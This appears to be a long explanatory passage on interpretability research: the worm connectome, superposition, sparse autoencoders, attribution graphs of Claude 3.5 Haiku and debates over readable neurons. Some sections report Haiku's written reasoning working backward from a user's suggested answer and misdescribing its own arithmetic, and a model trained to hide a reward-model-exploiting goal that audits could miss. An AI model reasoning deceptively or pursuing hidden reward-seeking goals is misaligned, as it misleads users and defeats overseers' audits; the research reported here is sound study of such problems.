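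After forty years, researchers can make some good predictions from the map. They can identify neurons that are critical for crawling, according to Sar and colleagues. Inhibiting several of the map's best-connected neurons also disrupts the overall pattern of activity across the brain. But the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour "remains unresolved".

The map is much less useful for predicting how a signal spreads. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond than distant ones. Yet a large fraction of the directly connected pairs showed no functional connection, and other pairs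 responded strongly even though a simulation based on the map predicted almost no response. Across all pairs, the simulation's predictions had an R² below zero, which means they were less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

The map doesn't reliably show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. When Randi and colleagues fitted these properties to their measurements, the predictions improved but remained poor. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't connected to. In mutant worms that lacked much of this signalling, the map's predictions were somewhat better, though still not good.

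Simulations of the worm work when recordings fill these gaps. Morrison and Young (2025) simulated 15 neurons that switch between forward and backward crawling much as the real ones do (*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*). They took the layout of the connections from the map, but estimated the signs and strengths of the chemical synapses from 22 recordings of worms. They also fed in the recorded activity of 112 other neurons. An earlier simulated worm responded to a poke as a real one would, but its makers had used machine learning to choose the values for its neurons (Asterisk, *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*).

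More measurements may solve much of this problem. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* proposes perturbing single neurons while recording from the rest of the network, and calls the worm a natural test bed. Muir (2026) writes in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years.

The worm is therefore weaker evidence about neural networks than it may seem, because its map lacks the settings that a network's weights provide. The chip is a better guide to what complete access can achieve, because nothing was missing from the data.

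### Does it matter that engineers designed the chip?

One objection is that a small team designed the 6502 to have separate modules, while evolution and training may not produce such clear divisions. Jonas and Kording say we should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, but they also note that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to analyse, since it has few modules, one type of transistor and no randomness. Lazebnik had already answered biologists who considered cells too complex for engineers' methods by arguing that an approach that is inefficient on a simple system is unlikely to be more useful on a complex one.

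This answer isn't conclusive, because a method can fail on a simple system for a reason that doesn't apply to a complex one. Every program on the 6502 uses the same adder, so we learn nothing about any one program by damaging it. But some parts of a brain or a trained network may specialise in particular tasks.

Lindsay proposes trained networks as a fairer test of neuroscience's tools, because the networks' units work roughly as neurons do and no engineer designed the solution. Lindsay even considers it an advantage that nobody knows the right answer beforehand, because researchers who know it can be guided by that knowledge and wrongly credit the method. Researchers can instead check a method's findings by using them to make a prediction and running the experiment.

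*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained in the usual way on tasks the experimenters had chosen, so the experimenters knew what the networks computed. One small network learned to report two independent facts about a string of bits, an easy one that depended linearly on the bits and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. It reported both perfectly on new examples, and the final step from activations to answer was of the same kind for both. But in the layer just before the answer, the easy fact explained more than 50% of the variance in the activity and the hard fact only about 5%. Researchers who looked for the main patterns in this activity would have found the easy fact and could have missed the hard one.

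Comparing networks with each other was misleading too. Representational similarity analysis checks whether pairs of inputs that produce similar responses in one system also do so in another. By this measure, a network that computed both facts looked very similar to one that computed only the easy fact, and very different from one that computed only the hard fact. Networks trained only on the hard fact did not look particularly similar even to each other.

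The XOR networks f and g show how this can happen. The neurons of f are silent for both 0, 0 and 1, 1, so its activations don't distinguish these two inputs. The neurons of g respond differently to these two inputs but identically to 0, 1 and 1, 0. Each network discards information that the other keeps, so no formula could convert the activations of one into those of the other, yet both give the same answers on bits. Lampinen and colleagues think that such alternatives account for part of the bias, since there are more ways to represent a nonlinear feature than a linear one. Another part arises because networks tend to learn easy features first. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained a network on the hard feature before the easy one.

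Tuning curves of single neurons are not reliable in trained networks either. Lindsay cites several studies in which the selectivity of individual neurons mattered far less to performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. Since these methods also mislead on systems that nobody designed, the chip's design can't be the whole reason they failed on it.

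Interventions have worked better on neural networks than they did on the chip, especially when researchers isolate a single computation, as Jonas and Kording recommended. Solinsky and Pakhomov gave Pythia-70m prompts such as "the men in the park", which need a plural verb. Using sparse autoencoders, they found features that marked the subject as plural, and when they removed these, the model produced singular verbs. Removing features for the singular had less effect, which suggests that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. Some other features were also active on plural nouns but had no influence on the verb, so recordings alone would not have shown which features mattered.

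This result covers one rule of grammar and doesn't explain how a model writes an essay. But it shows that researchers can learn more about trained networks than Jonas and Kording did about the chip, because they can choose inputs that require one operation and little else.

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) suggests that brains are easier to interpret than people often think, because neurons cannot fire at negative rates and have to save energy. Imposing these constraints on artificial networks makes them easier to interpret too. The paper calls its argument "a long way from substantiated", but if it is right, comparing ordinary trained networks with evolved brains makes the networks look easier to interpret than they are.

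### Is "neuron" the wrong word?

Solinsky and Pakhomov blame some of the early trouble in interpreting language models on words borrowed from other sciences. A biological neuron is a real object that scientists can measure and manipulate. They argue that researchers who called a row of weights a "neuron" wrongly came to think of it as the same kind of object. "Vector" caused a similar problem, because in physics each number in a vector has a meaning, such as a height or a distance. These expectations left researchers confused by polysemantic neurons, such as one in an image network that responded to both lipstick and wild boars.

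Mathematically, this complaint is about coordinates. A purely linear network can keep "noun", "singular" and "animal" in three separate positions, or spread each of them over all three, without changing its behaviour, so no single position has to mean anything. Solinsky and Pakhomov accept that nonlinear functions change this somewhat, because they act on each position separately and make the network more likely to give individual positions their own meaning. The complaint is therefore stronger for the residual stream than for the neurons of the MLP layers.

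They also object that a biological neuron sends something more like a complex message than a single number. It can take 1,000 artificial neurons to simulate one biological neuron, and they think this is a likely reason nobody has managed to simulate the worm. That may be part of the reason, but experiments by Randi and colleagues suggest that missing measurements are also a large part.

The word "neuron" probably did less harm than Solinsky and Pakhomov think. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists once hoped to explain object recognition by single cells that each stood for one thing, such as a face, then turned to the joint activity of many cells, and later to how this activity changes over time. Researchers studying image networks went through similar stages. If neuroscientists made the same mistake about real neurons, the word can't have been the only cause. Solinsky and Pakhomov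 themselves describe features as "symbols" in an alien language and compare cataloguing them to deciphering cuneiform. That metaphor also rests on an assumption, that the network has a vocabulary to decipher.

Defenders of the analogy reply that they use it to choose methods and do not claim that networks resemble brains. Lindsay points out that a tool only needs data that fit its assumptions. Neuroscientists can study two species with the same tool without assuming that both solve a task the same way, and using one tool on two systems is the main way they find out that the systems work differently. Toneva likewise warns that predicting brain activity well does not prove that a model works like a brain.

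Researchers have borrowed a great deal from neuroscience. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a linear probe is essentially the same method as multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists use on brain scans. Representational similarity analysis also came from neuroscience, but it gave misleading results in the experiments that Lampinen and colleagues describe. A method that works in one field may therefore not work in the other.

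Neuroscientists can also pass on what they have learned about how experiments mislead. Hu and colleagues describe zebra finches that stop singing at once when researchers suddenly silence a certain brain area, but recover after permanent damage to it. The sudden silencing had disrupted areas downstream. An ablation in a network is also sudden, so an immediate loss of some ability doesn't prove that the missing part normally produces that ability.

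Another example comes from mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in an area on each side of the brain predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Either side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown. When other components of a neural network compensate for an ablated one, researchers could similarly disable the suspected substitutes separately and then together.

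### What remains of the analogy

Biologists' method of inferring function from structure also works for artificial neural networks, provided that an experiment tests the inference. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) describes an example from fruit flies. Researchers knew of two subtypes of a visual cell called Dm3, whose fibres seemed randomly scattered. When they sorted the cells by their connections, they found a third subtype and saw that each of the three followed one axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. They predicted a circuit for seeing shapes from the wiring alone, and recordings from living flies later confirmed it. Research on curve detectors in InceptionV1 proceeded in much the same way.

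The assumption that neural networks have a natural unit like the cell has not held up so far, and neither has the assumption that a finding about one model will hold for the next. Each assumption needs its own evidence. Some researchers instead look for general laws of training, as physicists would, which might hold across models whatever their parts turn out to be.

We can still expect parts to have functions, but the chip shows that those functions may not match any behaviour an observer would name. Each transistor in the 6502 that stopped only one game when disabled had a function, such as helping to add two numbers. Similarly, a group of neurons that a model needs to deceive someone might turn out to track what different people know, which the model would also need to tell an honest story.

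## What has been learned by taking models apart?

Researchers could trace the curve circuits in InceptionV1 from neuron to neuron because each of those neurons detected one thing. They found few such neurons in language models, so they needed other parts to trace. Most have used the superposition hypothesis to look for these parts, because it suggests why a neuron responds to unrelated things and how to separate them.

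### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adds a bias from b and sets negative results to zero.

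Suppose there are three equally important features and only two dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so the third feature has to overlap with something. If the features are rarely active, the best arrangement is to place the three directions 120 degrees apart. The dot product of two such directions, each of length one, is cos 120° = −0.5. Elhage and colleagues call this overlap interference. With no bias, the network recovers the following:

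| Active features (strength 1) | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The model recovers a single active feature perfectly, because the two false readings are negative and ReLU sets them to zero. It recovers two active features at half strength, and three active features cancel completely.

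The triangle works better than giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third if the features are rarely active at the same time. If each feature is independently active one time in a hundred, the triangle has an average squared error of about 0.00015, while dropping the third feature gives an error of 0.01, more than 60 times as large. If each feature is active half the time, the triangle does slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.5.

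For inputs with one active feature, the loss has two parts:

L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum falls when the network represents more features, and the second is the penalty for interference. In the triangle both sums are zero. In a network without ReLU, every pair of features would add (−0.5)² = 0.25 to the second sum. Elhage and colleagues show that such a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

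Packing features more tightly produces positive interference, which ReLU doesn't remove. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats it as the harmful kind for this reason. Five directions spread evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so neighbours interfere by +0.31. The toy networks still arranged five features in a pentagon when each was inactive 90% of the time. They used a negative bias to cut off the small false readings and lengthened the vectors to compensate for the bias.

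Real networks have thousands of dimensions and therefore much more room. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The toy networks also tended to give opposite directions to features that never occurred together, which fits the InceptionV1 neurons that mostly detected dogs but also carried information about cars.

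Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of these results carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons also don't prove that superposition is present. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with one neuron that is either on or off, and four features that never occur together. Each feature calls for a different next word. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the network predicts that feature's word correctly and guesses among the other three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the network always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition.

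Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They concluded that changing the architecture would not produce language models with cleanly readable neurons, and instead tried to separate the features after training.

### Separating the features

The tool they chose was a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector x in two steps:

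f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = b_d + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

The first line computes how active each feature is. The second adds up the features' directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by its feature's activity, to get a reconstruction x̂. The directions together form a dictionary, and the b's are constants. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term penalises any difference between the reconstruction and the original. The second penalises total activity, so that the autoencoder describes each vector with few features. A larger λ leads to fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction.

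Accuracy alone could not determine the answer, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions allows infinitely many exact descriptions. The three directions of the triangle add up to zero, so the vector (1, 0) can be written as d₁ or as 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃. The first description has a total activity of 1 and the second of 4, so the penalty favours the first. Training also fixes the length of each direction at one, since otherwise the autoencoder could make the penalty very small by combining tiny activities with very long directions.

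The penalty also makes features too weak. With λ = 0.1, the activity for d₁ that gives the lowest total loss in this example is 0.95, although the true value is 1. Many later autoencoders instead use a rule called TopK, which keeps the k most active features and sets the rest to zero.

Bricken and colleagues applied their autoencoder to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained the autoencoder on 8 billion activation vectors, and the dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 features. They looked for a simple measure of success, comparable to a language model's loss, but did not find a satisfactory one.

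One test is to put the reconstructions back into the model and measure how much worse it performs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on GPT-4, using a dictionary of 16 million features. The model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Some of what GPT-4 gained from the other 90% was therefore in the activations that the dictionary failed to describe.

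### Tracing a single answer

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to imitate the MLPs instead of copying their activations. This method produced the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

At each layer l, the transcoder reads the residual stream x(l) and computes its features' activations a(l). It then imitates the output of that layer's MLP using features from this layer and all earlier ones:

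a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l)x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l)a(1) + D(2→l)a(2) + … + D(l→l)a(l)

The matrices E and D are the encoder and the decoders, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a penalty on activity. This penalty levels off for strongly active features, so it is closer to a count of the active features than to a sum of their strengths. In the largest version for Haiku, an average of 235 features were active per token and the reconstruction error was about 22%.

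Features that write to many layers make explanations shorter. When researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer and gave the model an analogy about Zagreb and Copenhagen, one path ran through seven Copenhagen features in a row, each passing the same information to the next. A cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer. But Ameisen and colleagues note that if the original model does pass the information from layer to layer, the shorter explanation describes the wrong mechanism.

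The next step is to build a replacement model, in which the transcoder replaces all the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer model, using text where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's most likely token matched the original's in 50% of cases.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the transcoder's errors by adding fixed error terms. They also freeze the rescaling factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The resulting local replacement model produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

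Freezing these parts makes the direct effects between features linear, which is what makes an attribution graph possible. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the weight between the two in the local replacement model. If a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 on a feature that promotes the word "Austin", its edge is 0.8. A target's incoming edges add up to its total input before the threshold. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the error terms.

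Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They convert each edge into one node's share of the influence on another and collect these shares in a matrix A. The sum A + A² + A³ + … gives each node's influence on every other along paths of one step, two steps and so on. The researchers first remove nodes with little influence on the output, then weak edges. With the usual settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group related features by hand to make it readable.

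Finally, they return to the original model and change the activations of a group of features to see whether the effects match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups and labels before measuring any effects, which kept them from fitting their explanation to the results. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first on the second. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but became much worse over many layers.

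### What happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Haiku could name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas either by working out that the state is Texas or by remembering a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both. In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut in which Dallas promoted "Austin" directly.

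The interventions supported the idea that the model works in separate steps. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. For the swap that produced Sacramento, the researchers took the California features from a prompt about Oakland, so they hadn't picked them for their effect on the Dallas prompt. When they substituted places that were not US states, they sometimes needed a much stronger intervention.

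The researchers had Haiku continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This surprised the researchers, who had expected it to choose a rhyme when it got to the last word.

These features also shaped the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted the word "like", which set up the comparison with a starving rabbit, and suppressing them made the model write a line ending in "habit". The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that the model can prepare a rhyme in advance, but the researchers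 found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned words.

Haiku incorrectly described its own method for adding numbers. It answered 36 + 59 correctly and, when asked how, replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph instead shows two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other contains a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5. Together they lead to 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

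Lindsey and colleagues computed a graph for the conversation in which they asked for the explanation. It contained the same features, so the model had not switched methods. They attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and to explain addition separately during training. It learned to explain by imitating explanations people had written, and nothing in that process required the explanation to match the calculation.

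The feature for 6 and 9 is also active well outside arithmetic. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The model uses the same part to date citations as it does for sums, which would be hard to guess from its behaviour.

On a harder problem, Haiku's written reasoning differed from its computation in a more troubling way. The researchers asked for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't compute directly, and said they had got 4. In its written steps, the model gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. According to the graph, it had got the 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written reasoning consistently changed to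 reach the new number. On a problem the model could solve, a wrong suggestion did not change its final answer.

Other experiments tested how general the features are. Haiku used many of the same features to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, found using an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. However, they had to set the new features to about six times their normal strength, so the experiment is better evidence of what the features can do than of what they usually do.

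### Where the graphs run out

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Sometimes the transcoder fails to describe the activations. The researchers asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled letters and irregular capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Nothing feeds into an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual prompts because they learn from more ordinary text.

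Attention is a more systematic gap in the graphs. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model located it. The model has attention heads that search for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next, a mechanism researchers had already worked out in much smaller models. The graph omits this mechanism because Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph shows the model copying the letter next to the right answer but not how it identified that answer.

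The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default in conversations, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents a fact about someone, we would need to know why the "can't answer" features were off. Researchers can look for such features by comparing a famous name, like Michael Jordan, with an invented one, Michael Batkin, but they have to suspect in advance that such features are involved.

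Because of these limits, finding nothing wrong inside a model would be only weak evidence that it is safe. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had been deliberately trained to seek high scores from the flawed programs that rate responses during training, and to hide this goal. Features representing those flaws were active in all 100 short chats tested. Suppressing them reduced how often the model added an unrequested verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%. But the researchers knew which goal they were looking for, and they warn that in an audit without such a clue, their method would very probably miss important computations.

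### Interpretable features in a random network

If an autoencoder's features reflect what a model has learned, an untrained model should yield few that people can interpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

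To score a feature, the researchers had a language model read text on which the feature was active and write a description. They then marked tokens in other passages and asked the language model which marks matched the description. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. For comparison, the researchers ran the trained models with each token's input replaced by fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to around chance.

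This is probably because text is already sparse, in that most words appear rarely. A random network may do little more than pass on which word it received, so an autoencoder could correctly find a feature for the word "serendipitous" in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues show with small simulated networks that this explanation is plausible, but they do not settle whether it is complete.

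Heap and colleagues' own data provide part of a reply. In the trained models, features in later layers were less and less tied to single words, whereas those in the random networks stayed specific to one or a few. The scores did not reflect this difference because a feature for a single word is very easy to describe. By contrast, Bricken and colleagues found that such scores did separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and another team found that autoencoders recovered much more from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues answer that the difference between trained and random networks shrinks as language models grow, and that useful concepts in chess may not be rare in the way that words are.

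This is a serious objection to counting well-labelled features as evidence of understanding. It weakens the rhyming experiment much less, because a random network writes no couplets and has no planned word for researchers to replace. A feature is convincing when changing it alters a learned behaviour in a way that researchers predicted from its label.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared.

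Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One autoencoder for the small model Pythia-160m had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored well. The closest available match in the second dictionary responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. Any single dictionary therefore probably misses interpretable features. Larger dictionaries agreed less, though we would expect them to agree more if they were converging on a complete list. TopK autoencoders also agreed less than those with the older penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features the model truly uses.

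Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable answer in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and checked how often each feature reappeared. Features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but most came back either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or parts of words. Removing them did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

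The unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run. This can happen because a region with several dimensions has no unique set of axes. We can describe any point on a map by how far north and east it is, or equally well by how far north-east and north-west. Similarly, two autoencoders may divide up the same information along different axes.

This is a good reason not to treat every unshared feature as noise. But it also supports Paulo and Belrose's conclusion, because if several sets of axes work equally well, none can be singled out as the model's own. The 75% figure may not apply to the largest models, since Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger models and dictionaries.

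### From one prompt to the whole model

An attribution graph covers a single response, so knowing how Haiku got from Dallas to Austin doesn't tell us how it handles countries, or even whether it always treats Texas this way. Ameisen and colleagues say the eventual goal is a set of interpretable parts whose connections hold for every input, and that their method falls short of that goal.

They could in principle read such connections from the transcoder's weights, which don't depend on the prompt, but the obstacle is again interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly all of them overlap somewhat, and two that are never active together can have a large weight between them. Such weights don't harm the model, for the same reason that the triangle's −0.5 doesn't when only one feature is active. But they fill the wiring diagram with connections that have no effect on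 behaviour.

One remedy is to weight each connection by how often its two features are active together. When the researchers did this for a feature that promotes the names of games, many more of its strongest connections made sense. However, the method hides a feature that keeps another inactive, because the two are rarely active together.

Narrowing the domain worked better. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections among these features were interpretable, and they formed a general version of the circuit for 36 + 59. So researchers can get beyond a single prompt when they can list every relevant input and its correct answer. Even here, the team had mislabelled several features when relying on examples of ordinary text. For instance, they had taken the feature for adding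 6 and 9 to be one for sums ending in 5. Such mistakes are probably more common with features for refusals or deception, which have no complete table of inputs.

### What counts as a feature?

The remaining problems stem from the difficulty of defining a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures like "cat plus car". They also considered counting only properties that people can understand, which would exclude any that a model uses but people don't understand. They preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admitted that this was slightly circular. In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues, 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profit organisations, still found no satisfying formal definition.

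Autoencoders rely on sparsity as a stand-in for meaning, and this can go wrong in a predictable way. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with "e" and another for "elephant". Both should be active on the word "elephant", but training penalizes two active features more than one. It may therefore produce a feature for words that begin with "e" except "elephant". A feature for dangerous requests could similarly fail to activate on some of them, and nobody would notice by looking at the requests that do activate it.

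Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Some researchers are trying dictionaries with several levels, which can contain both broad and narrow features.

A dictionary may also lack the concept somebody needs. Sharkey and colleagues mention that autoencoders trained on general text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while ones trained on conversations did. This may partly explain why autoencoders have done poorly on some practical tasks. Other concepts may not fit the method at all, because it assumes that every feature is a single direction, and researchers have found features that take up several dimensions or are not linear.

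These methods also don't explain the weights directly. They divide up activations, which are the inputs and outputs of a mechanism, and researchers must then work out what happens in between. Sharkey and colleagues think it is still unclear whether superposition is true of neural networks or merely a useful assumption. If it is merely useful, there may be a better way to divide a model into parts.

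## Are individual neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to learned features because the neurons of language models seemed unreadable, and figures from 2023 supported that view. Bricken and colleagues had a rater score neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An automated project at OpenAI that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

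Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and co-wrote *Zoom In*, now thinks the field misread its evidence. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons have a function people can understand, so researchers can study a network directly instead of untangling it first. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

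The dispute that followed involves three claims that are easily confused. The weakest is that people or AI agents can give most neurons a sensible label. A stronger claim is that the label predicts when the neuron will be active and how it affects the model's output. The strongest is that we can understand the whole model by putting together its labelled neurons.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and for years it was the standard example of a neuron with two unrelated functions. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), describes new evidence that a fox's pointed face, flames and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat also excite the neuron, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it.

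The older reading relied on images generated to excite the neuron as strongly as possible. Because InceptionV1 was trained on many photographs of cats and dogs, this procedure tended to add whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function. Cammarata's newer method generates images that activate the network more like real photographs do, and it also searches for what suppresses the neuron most.

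Cammarata also withdraws the interpretation of the car circuit in *Zoom In*, in which the network seemed to store cars in neurons for dogs. According to 雷峰网, these neurons detect objects that face the camera squarely and look the same on both sides, as dogs and cars both can. If the network had stored cars there, later neurons would have to recover them from that combination, and Cammarata found none that do. The car circuit was the only one of its kind Cammarata had seen, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

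The best-known example of superposition in a real network is therefore in serious doubt. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the toy networks do store three features in two dimensions, and polysemantic neurons are not the same thing as superposition. A neuron can also look polysemantic because people lack the concept it tracks. A discussion under the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gave the example of entropy. Entropy increases when two gases mix, and also on other occasions that seem unrelated, so a neuron that tracked it would puzzle anyone who hadn't heard of it.

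Cammarata attributes most of the remaining puzzles to recursive generalization, in which each new thing a neuron learns to detect during training builds on something it already detects. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

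This explanation could be made to fit almost any neuron, because with enough steps in between we could connect almost any two things. Leiphone's article describes a neuron that starts by responding to yellow rapeseed flowers and, by way of round things and dogs in flower fields, ends up responding to broccoli. The idea is still testable, because the steps should appear in order during training, and Cammarata reports that they do in every case examined so far. Correctly predicting what a neuron will respond to next would be even more convincing.

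### More room and less room

When Cammarata first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were readable. Cammarata has since retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. Now 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret, which suggests that the difficulty lay partly in the network and partly in the tools. Retraining the original architecture still produces messy deep layers, although Cammarata says that even there the least readable neurons have only spread to neighbouring features.

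Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small networks, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds. The small networks were no harder to read than the larger ones, though they should have been if limited capacity leads networks to combine unrelated things in one neuron.

雷峰网 describes a more extreme test in which Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were readable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to round shapes.

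These tests are less decisive for language than for pictures. Elhage and colleagues found superposition in toy networks when features were rarely active. Curves and round shapes appear in most photographs, but a language model must represent many things that hardly ever come up, such as a particular minor politician or an obscure file format. Letting these rare features share neurons would help far more than doing the same with common ones like curves.

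*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests this in language models. Its models switch off all but the most active neurons in each MLP, and most of their neurons have a single meaning. This is surprising because Bricken and colleagues had given up on getting such neurons by changing the architecture. The researchers knew what the neurons meant, so they could trace how compression makes neurons polysemantic. A lack of room therefore does seem to make neurons in language models harder to read. Whether this counts against Cammarata depends on whether the meanings combined in a neuron are unrelated or merely broad.

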